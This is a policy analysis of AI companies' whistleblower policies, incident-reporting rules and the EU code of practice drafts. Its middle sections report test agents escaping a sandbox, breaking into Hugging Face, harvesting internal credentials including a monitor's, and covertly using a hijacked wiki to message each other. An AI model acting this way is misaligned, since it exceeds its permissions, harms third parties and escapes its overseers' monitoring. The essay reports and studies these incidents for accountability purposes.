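| Company | What the public can read | People covered | Anonymous two-way reporting | Information on external reporting | Exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Overall |
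|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full policy | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Google | Code of conduct | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 7 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Brief statements | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Code of ethics | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Brief statement | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
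| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

A zero can mean that the institute found no information, so DeepSeek may have a policy it hasn't published. The differences among the top three are too small to matter much. The ratings on individual criteria are more useful. A freelance tester would want to know that Google and Meta scored full marks for the range of people they cover, which ideally includes contractors, suppliers and former staff. An engineer afraid of being identified would care more about Anthropic's anonymous system.

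The four leading companies score best on their written promises. All four received full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation they forbid and for protecting staff whose reports turn out to be honest mistakes. They also promise to protect people who report violations of the company's own safety framework, which would cover the engineer whose employer skipped its biological-weapons tests.

The companies do much worse at putting their promises into practice. OpenAI earned full marks for committing to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Anthropic earned no points for either, and Google earned only two points for feedback. No company showed that it checks for retaliation in the year after an investigation closes, or that outsiders audit its system. Only Meta scored anything for training its staff. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless concluded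 that Meta's "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" undermines its reasonable policy scores.

A promise to protect people who report breaches of a safety framework also does little if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, so an employee who sees her company continue developing a dangerous model would struggle to show that it had broken a commitment. The scores measure only what companies have written down, though, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

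Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. The same calculation for the institute's whistleblower ratings gives about 7.8 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic.

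The promises companies have already made offer a practical argument for putting whistleblower commitments in a code. The drafters could collect the best promise any company has made on each point, such as Anthropic's anonymous system and OpenAI's deadlines, and ask every signatory to match it. Companies could hardly call a promise unworkable when a competitor already makes it, although no company has yet tried to keep all these promises at once. Whether staff could enforce them is a separate legal question.

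### How much the known cases prove

Most of the publicly known disputes about AI safety took place at OpenAI. This doesn't show that OpenAI treats its critics worst, because its employees may be unusually outspoken, journalists watch it closely, and several of the people it dismissed were willing to fight in public. The Future of Life Institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which have almost no visible whistleblower protections. Staff there may have had nothing to report or been too frightened to speak up.

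The known cases are also hard to interpret individually. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the real cause was a memo about poor cybersecurity that he had shared with the board. According to thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him it would not have fired him without the memo. If that is accurate, it is much stronger evidence of retaliation than timing alone, but it is still one side's account.

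Judges sometimes reject claims of retaliation. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in London, claimed that the company made her redundant because she had reported a manager's sexual misconduct. A judge dismissed all three of her claims, including the one for whistleblowing. Most disputes never reach a judgment, and the public may learn nothing about those that settle.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many employees raise concerns. Three dismissals in a year would be less worrying if managers had thanked hundreds of other employees for reporting dangers than if only five employees had reported any. A company might have no public cases because its policy works well and managers fix problems early, or because employees are too scared to speak up.

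Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. The Future of Life Institute suggests anonymous surveys showing that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. All nine developers scored zero on its test of whether companies measure how well their reporting systems work, including how often retaliation occurs.

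## What do codes and laws make AI companies disclose, and does it work?

The EU code and some American laws make AI developers disclose a good deal about their models, though regulators receive far more of this information than the public. Outsiders can't see how well the companies' whistleblower policies work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and lawyers still disagree about whether the rules required OpenAI to report it to anyone.

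### What the AI Office learns before a release

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU code must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. According to the text that Zacherl maintains, the company must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must provide all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

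Some of these requirements make it harder for a company to show officials only favorable results. The company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. It must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used none. It may not redact anything unless national security law requires it to. If the engineer's employer had skipped its biological-weapons tests, it would have to either omit the results, which an attentive official might notice, or invent them.

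In the report, a signatory also describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do the work. Few companies would tell the public this much about their research.

A signatory must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it must also send a new version at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month.

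If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the code lets the company send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before officials see the complete test results. The code also lets smaller companies give less detail.

### What the public can read

The code's public disclosure requirements shrank during drafting. Under the second draft, from December 2024, companies were expected to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. Under the final text, they publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company does not have to publish a summary for a model it considers at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

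The new condition mainly gives companies discretion. A company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and an outsider who finds no summary can't tell whether the model posed little risk or the company preferred not to publish. The need for secrecy alone does not explain the change, because the second draft already let companies remove sensitive passages.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no such condition. A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false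 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The large developers must also send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries cover some models that the public never sees.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publication duties from January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. Companies are unlikely to write a separate public report for each continent, so European readers may learn more from disclosures required by the American statutes than from those required by the EU's own code.

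### How quickly companies must report incidents

The EU code is stricter than the American laws once something has gone wrong. The table compares the deadlines for a first report.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
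| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| Paris Call | Serious incidents | None |

The EU deadlines start when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company has done about it. If the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

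The American reports are much less detailed. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the legal research group LawAI write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) that state laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. They also note that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The harm required ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Officials would probably hear about a disaster on that scale without a report.

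The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a pledge from November 2026, is vaguer still. Six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the pledge sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. An employee would find it hard to show that her company had broken it, since even a very late alert might comply.

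### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment with no open internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software, and searched for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

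| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent getting disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts on-call staff, who decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the agents used |
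| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face through a different flaw |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own models and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. But this first disclosure was incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models had broken into four accounts on four services. OpenAI did not name them but promised to notify the owners.

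The public did not learn about the May and June warnings until OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the agents had also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Arnold and Llerena asked in July whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before the attack. No state law required the company to answer, and it took five weeks to do so.

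None of these disclosures clearly resulted from a duty in an AI law or code. Telling a software maker about a flaw is long-standing good practice in cybersecurity, and Arnold and Llerena describe OpenAI's public summary as voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in the same week as the technical report, and that other states' attorneys general had also made requests. Under general law, attorneys general can force a company to answer questions, but they usually do so only after learning of a possible problem from another source.

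### Did any rule require a report?

Under California law, the answer depends on the one category of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the breach may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all of them, as the law requires. The agents might have been deceiving OpenAI, or they might have been using every means available to finish a task.

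OpenAI's later report slightly strengthens the case for a duty to report. In it, OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, and calls it "a critical shift in the security landscape". A company that believes this would struggle to argue that the breach revealed nothing new about the risks. But the definition still requires deception, and forging a software token to fool a server isn't obviously the same as deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that reports exist to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require a company to have it before the duty to report begins.

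The EU rules look more promising because a cyberattack is on the code's list and OpenAI signed the code in full, but they may not cover the model chiefly responsible for the break-in, which was never for sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market, and the AI Act also excludes research and testing before that point. If the five-day deadline did apply, it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack.

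But GPT-5.6 Sol was for sale, and it also took part in the attack. One agent running on it made a Hugging Face server execute code and reveal temporary credentials, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI stresses that these agents ran without the safeguards its customers get, but that may not help the company, because the code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. This seems to be the strongest argument that OpenAI owed the AI Office a report on the attack, at least about Sol's part in it, but no court has considered the argument.

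Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as Gao reported in August. OpenAI's account is consistent with his complaint, because its chapter on the initial response lists outsiders it worked with, including Hugging Face, JFrog, METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike, but no regulator. This doesn't prove that nobody contacted the EU, since companies and officials can keep such contacts confidential. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) shows that the European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August.

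Benifei's complaint is weaker as a point about speed, because even if the five-day rule had applied, OpenAI could have met it by reporting on 25 July, four days after its blog post. A report would have helped the AI Office mainly because OpenAI would have had to set out the chain of events that led to the attack. Officials might then have heard about the May and June warnings a month before everyone else.

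The AI Office eventually requested this information itself after judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests covering security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month.

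### The hijacked wiki

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. By then its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web.

OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission this time. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed its arrival but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". If OpenAI filed only after the researchers had published, the duty gave officials little information they couldn't have read in the news.

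It is also unclear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so the incident does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. Yet a safety regulator would want to know that AI agents had set up a hidden meeting place and used it for two months. The code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss alone, and mentions near misses only as a reason to update a model report or as background in a report on something worse.

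OpenAI has said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and has promised its own disclosure framework. A future version of the EU code could set a longer deadline for incidents like this one, perhaps 30 days, and ask for less detail. Arnold and Llerena suggest a test that would cover such incidents. They think the duty to report should depend on whether an event is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks, for example because it was unexpected or a safeguard failed.

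### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Companies also publish safety reports that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's periodic risk reports are the most detailed, and METR has checked some of them with access to information that other outsiders don't have.

These reports cover, among other things, how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster research could leave regulators and a company's own safety staff less time to react to new dangers. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

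In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR cautiously attributed most of this speed-up to AI's help with the research. It also reviewed the August report and found that it had understated the acceleration.

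This doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone. The two estimates measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the models' progress with an earlier period. The August report also covered events only up to mid-July. But METR criticized the August report itself, so the later date of METR's assessment can't fully explain the disagreement. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's more modest description.

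Readers can't check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because METR disclosed the November redactions, readers at least know that most of the best evidence is missing.

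Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but it applies much less to a regulator that must keep the information confidential. The EU model report must describe how a company has used a model to develop other models, and the AI Office is entitled to a version without commercial redactions. The Office could therefore ask for evidence that METR could not publish, at least if it concerns a model on the EU market.

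Outside review can also improve a report before a disagreement becomes serious. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it published its original and updated reviews, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public text. This worked because Anthropic chose to give METR access, which a company with more to hide could decline to do.

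### How disclosure duties and insiders help each other

A disclosure duty gives an employee a rule to cite. Suppose an engineer knows that her company discovered a serious cyberattack by one of its released models three weeks ago and has told no one. If the AI Act required the company to report the attack, its failure to do so is an infringement, which she can report to the AI Office with the whistleblower protection that EU law has offered since August 2026. In California, a deliberately false statement about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53, so the general Labor Code protects an employee who reports it to the authorities. Without these duties, both employees could complain only that their company had kept quiet or sounded too optimistic, which is usually legal.

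The duty to disclose in turn depends on insiders. The EU deadlines, for example, begin when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious incident, and only insiders know when that happened. An employee who attended the meeting where the company learned of it can tell an official whether the reported date is true.

Sometimes the people who write a report don't know enough to make it complete. According to OpenAI, an internal team had seen the agents' improvised message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't see its significance. An honest report from those leaders would have left the message board out. A reporting channel that passed the team's observations to senior leaders might have prevented the attack, or at least made the company's later account more complete.

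The two employees who had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring were in a different position, since the right people had read their emails. The employees said that the company added no security measures afterwards, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. If a rule had required OpenAI to report near misses during internal testing, they could have told the executives that failing to report them was a violation, and gone to a regulator if that didn't work.

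Disclosure duties and whistleblower protections only work if someone notices the problem. None of the monitoring in place caught the wiki takeover, so for a while nobody could disclose it or blow the whistle. Disclosure duties are therefore much more useful when a company also has to monitor its models properly. The EU code calls for signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and social media posts, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report them.

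### Cost, box-ticking and careful wording

Companies could reasonably object that this reporting takes time away from safety work. Anthropic's August report was part of a 186-page set of documents. But much of the work is in running the tests and investigating the incidents, which a responsible developer would do anyway. The objection barely applies to the state incident reports, because they are so short.

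Arnold and Llerena suggest two sensible ways to make fuller reports less burdensome. A company in an emergency could send a simple notice and provide details once it has regained control. For less urgent matters, regulators could accept periodic reports, which would also avoid rushed assessments just before a release. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a badly designed duty can discourage companies from assessing risks. If a company must disclose only the risk assessments it carries out, and no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it can save itself trouble by carrying out fewer.

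The workload for regulators may be a bigger problem. The AI Office has 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission has asked for 38 more. These teams must read every signatory's model reports, including updates at least twice a year for the leading models. If nobody has time to read the reports, they would be a box-ticking exercise even if the companies wrote them conscientiously.

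Regnier insisted that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The AI Office's actions so far support this, since it rejected the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered and asked for better ones. The random test samples also make it harder to satisfy the code with empty phrases. But almost five months after the Hugging Face attack, officials had not decided whether to open an investigation. And nobody outside the AI Office can judge how good the model reports are.

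The most persistent problem is that companies write these documents with lawyers and journalists in mind. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is probably true, but it is a gentle way to say that a test continued after staff had traced an alert to it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission tries to encourage frankness by making clear that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Confidentiality should also help, because a company can be more open with an official than with its competitors and people who might sue it.

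A company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, as Arnold and Llerena observe. A common duty to disclose would reduce this disadvantage, since every developer would have to report the same kinds of failure.

Some public reports are still surprisingly frank. Anthropic revealed in August that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi admitted being wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because the company had disclosed so many alarming things that it didn't have to. But the praise was conditional on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the report can't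 check that, though some of the company's employees can.

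## What did the EU code of practice say about whistleblowers, draft by draft?

Experts drafted four versions of the EU code's whistleblower provisions in eight months. The second, from December 2024, was the most detailed, with reporting channels, deadlines and six possible measures of whether companies were keeping their commitments. The final text of July 2025 has no separate commitment on whistleblowers and mentions them only among its examples of a healthy "risk culture". On a few points, though, its wording is the broadest of the four.

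| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the code | Measure 19 | Commitment 18 | Commitment II.13 | Examples in Measure 8.3 |
| Internal channel | Promised, without details | Promised, with details | Only in a proposed recital | An example |
| Deadlines for replying to reports | None | 7 days and 3 months | Only in a proposed recital | None |
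| Retaliation | "Appropriate" protections | Promise to protect against all forms | Promise not to retaliate | Not retaliating is an example |
| People protected | "Covered persons" | People covered by the Whistleblowing Directive | Any worker | Any person who learned of the risk through work for the company |
| Companies with fewer than 50 staff | Included | Encouraged to take part | Included | Included |
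| Telling staff about an AI Office mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, every year | No |

### The first draft

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Under Measure 19, a very short measure on whistleblowing, signatories would set up whistleblowing channels and give "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities". They would also tell employees about any mailbox the AI Office opened for whistleblower complaints.

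The draft did not define which people or activities it covered, but it quoted Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Whistleblowing Directive to breaches of the Act. Most readers would therefore have assumed that the Directive's definitions applied.

The drafters also asked participants which other parts of the Directive to highlight or clarify, and whether additional whistleblower measures might help companies assess and reduce systemic risk. The second question was more ambitious, because it invited people to propose protections that the law did not already provide. The feedback the drafters reported a month later was mostly about the Directive.

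### Commitment 18: the law repeated, with indicators

Commitment 18 of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added the missing details. Companies with more than 50 employees would run whistleblowing channels and protect people as the Directive requires. Under the draft's summary of the Directive's main duties, a company would need a secure internal channel for written and spoken reports, and an impartial person or department to acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It would also have to keep proper records, explain how to report internally and externally, and protect whistleblowers from any retaliation.

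The draft merely encouraged smaller companies to do the same, and in particular to tell employees at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox.

The drafters explained that "a variety of stakeholders" had wanted the code to repeat the Directive's most important obligations. Repeating them would have given few new rights to staff whom the Directive already covered. The main benefit would have been that employees could find their employer's duties in a short document the company had publicly signed, without looking up their country's version of the Directive.

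The six proposed indicators were more original. A company could show that it was keeping Commitment 18 by having:

- a written policy setting out which reports it protects, how it investigates them and how protection varies between countries
- a plan for telling staff and others about the policy
- training or other awareness work at least once a year
- an anonymous internal channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk
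- records of the AI-related reports it received, sorted by type of concern
- records of how quickly it replied and acted

Some of this went beyond the Directive, which lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. A dedicated channel would also have let the engineer whose employer skipped its biological-weapons tests report to people who knew what the tests were for. A general compliance hotline might have handled her report alongside complaints about expenses.

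The records of reports and response times might have been the most useful part, because outsiders know little about the concerns that AI employees raise. Another commitment in the same draft committed signatories to keeping evidence of their whistleblower policies and of how they had told people about them, and the AI Office could request this evidence. With access to the records as well, an official could have seen how many concerns a company received and whether it left them unanswered for months.

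However, Commitment 18 may have been weaker than it looks. The drafters called the indicators preliminary, and they later wrote that some readers had misread another commitment's indicators as compulsory.

### Commitment II.13: a promise not to retaliate

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced Commitment 18 with a single sentence, Commitment II.13. Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks from their models, and would tell workers at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such information.

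This time the drafters explained that some stakeholders feared a summary of the Directive might diverge from the Directive and make the law less clear, but several small companies and civil society groups wanted the code to mention the Directive. As a compromise, the drafters proposed moving the summary, including the channels and deadlines, into a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret a text but contains no commitments.

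The worry about divergence was reasonable, and Commitment 18 in the second draft did differ slightly from the Directive. The Directive requires an internal channel at companies with 50 or more workers, but the draft bound companies with "more than 50 employees" and encouraged those with "less than 50", which left out companies with exactly 50.

However, the second draft had said that its summary was incomplete and that the law still applied in full. A court probably would not have excused a company from the Directive because of a mistake in a voluntary code. The worry is a good reason to cite the Directive instead of paraphrasing it, but not to remove the anonymous channel or the records of response times, which the draft had added to what the Directive required.

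Those indicators disappeared because the drafters dropped all indicators from the code. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. But the third draft no longer listed evidence of a whistleblower policy among the documents for companies to keep, which weakened this part of the reporting.

The most interesting change was to the legal basis. Commitment 18 relied on Article 87, which covers reports of breaches. Commitment II.13 relied mainly on Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The drafters did not explain how whistleblower protection relates to Article 55, but a company that punishes people for reporting risks will have trouble assessing them.

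The drafters called the new promise "modest" and presented it as a way to help staff at companies too small for the Directive. It would also have covered workers who provided information about a systemic risk without showing that anyone had broken a rule, so the engineer could have relied on it even if her company's early release was lawful. This would have narrowed the widest gap in general law without asking companies to accept a commitment unconnected to the AI Act.

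The promise also had a serious gap, because it covered only reports to authorities. If the engineer told her manager about the skipped tests and lost her job for it, Commitment II.13 would not have protected her. The Directive protects internal reports only if they concern a breach.

The third draft protected outside researchers more than employees. Companies would have promised not to take legal or technical action against researchers for testing their released models or publishing the results, if the researchers met conditions such as leaving confidential user data alone and following the company's disclosure process, which could make them wait up to 30 days before publishing. An employee who found a flaw in a model would have been promised protection only for reporting it to the authorities.

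### Measure 8.3: examples of a healthy risk culture

In the final text, not retaliating is one of seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promote such a culture and to take appropriate measures so that the people who manage systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The seven examples are joined by "and/or" in the copy maintained by Zacherl, one of the drafters.

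Two of the examples concern whistleblowers directly. One is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making the policy easy to find, perhaps on a website. The other is not retaliating against people who report systemic risks. The remaining five include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use, with managers acting on the reports.

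Because these are only examples, a company that never sends its staff the policy has not necessarily broken the code. It could instead point to its surveys and its leaders' speeches about safety. A company that fired someone for writing to the AI Office would find it harder to show that it had complied, since an official could reasonably see the dismissal as evidence of an unhealthy culture, whatever the surveys found.

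Some summaries of the code make this part sound firmer than it is. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists whistleblower protections among the things signatories "must" ensure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) more accurately describes the annual notice as an example when it cites Measure 8.3 in its assessment of companies' whistleblowing records. This assessment also shows that an optional example can have some influence, since outsiders can still judge companies by it.

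Measure 8.3 is based on an earlier measure about risk culture, which the third draft kept separate from the promise not to retaliate. The earlier measure suggested rewarding staff who flag systemic risks internally, while the final text refers more generally to incentives against excessive risk-taking. But the final text also removed an option that let companies satisfy the measure by following certain international risk-management standards.

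### What the final text lost and gained

Most obviously, the final text omits the separate commitment on whistleblowers. All three drafts had one, and because it stood alone, a signatory could not choose a different way to satisfy it. The final text also contains no duty to set up an internal reporting channel and no deadlines for answering reports.

For many workers in the EU, the law makes up for this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a recital stating that Measure 8.3 does not affect anyone's obligations under the Directive. A company with 50 or more workers in the EU must therefore still have a channel and meet the deadlines. Unlike the recital proposed in March, the final one does not list these duties, so a worker who reads only the code will not learn what they are.

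The drafters also removed the notice about the AI Office's mailbox. Every draft would have had companies tell staff about the mailbox if the AI Office opened one, but the final text replaced this notice with one about the company's own policy. Four months later, in November 2025, the Office launched its whistleblower tool. A good policy will mention the tool anyway, and the Directive requires larger employers to explain how to report externally. But employees at companies with poor policies especially need to be told about the tool, and those policies may not mention it.

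Most of the improvements in the final text are in who and what the non-retaliation example covers. Commitment II.13 covered "any worker", whereas the final text covers "any person" who acquired the information through work for the signatory. That should include freelance testers and former employees, whether or not they count as workers, but it would not cover an independent researcher who never worked for the signatory.

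The third draft explained what retaliation meant only in the proposed recital. The final text lists dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment, and covers any other "direct or indirect detrimental action". The reference to legal action addresses a gap in most American whistleblower laws. The list does not mention equity, but cancelling a former employee's shares would surely count as a detrimental action.

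The final text may also protect people who go public, because it refers to a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities about systemic risks. The words "to competent authorities" could apply to both verbs or only to the second. People do not normally publish things to an authority, so the example more naturally reads as covering public disclosure too. If so, it is more generous than the Directive, which protects people who go public only under certain conditions. A company's lawyers would probably prefer the narrower reading, and an employee would be unwise to rely on this phrase alone when deciding whether to call a journalist.

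The final text also adds a test of reasonable belief, which Commitment II.13 did not explicitly contain. The test looks restrictive, but it also reassures people who fear being mistaken.

Like Commitment II.13, the example is not limited to people whose contracts fall under EU law. A Californian employee who writes to the AI Office could therefore argue that her employer should not punish her for it, even though the Directive probably gives her no claim. This difference between the code and general law could affect more people than any other, because so many leading developers are American.

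### Reactions and missing explanations

The second and third drafts included notes explaining what the drafters had changed and why, but the final chapter does not, so their reasons for turning a firm promise into an example remain unknown. The public criticisms of the earlier drafts do not explain the change either.

The clearest criticism of the changes came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its director, Gaia Marcus, responded to the third draft by saying, without going into detail, that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft" and the whistleblower protections "seemingly stripped back".

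Marcus was right about reporting channels, which the first two drafts promised and Commitment II.13 of the third did not. Her criticism on retaliation is less convincing, because the first draft offered only "appropriate" protections, while the third made a clear promise that also covered reports of dangers that break no rule. Her description would fit the final text better, although she wrote it four months before that text appeared.

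She also thought that the draft relied largely on safety practices companies already had, which made it more useful as a compliance tool than as a way of raising standards. That description does not fit the whistleblower provisions well, because few developers had published a whistleblower policy when the third draft appeared. A firm duty to publish one would have changed what most of them did. Marcus welcomed the plan to update the code regularly, and an update could restore some of what the drafters removed.

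Technology companies objected strongly to other parts of the drafts. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, argued in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* that the third draft introduced measures with no legal basis in the AI Act. The post's examples included mandatory outside testing, detailed rules for evaluation teams and new copyright procedures, but not the promise to whistleblowers.

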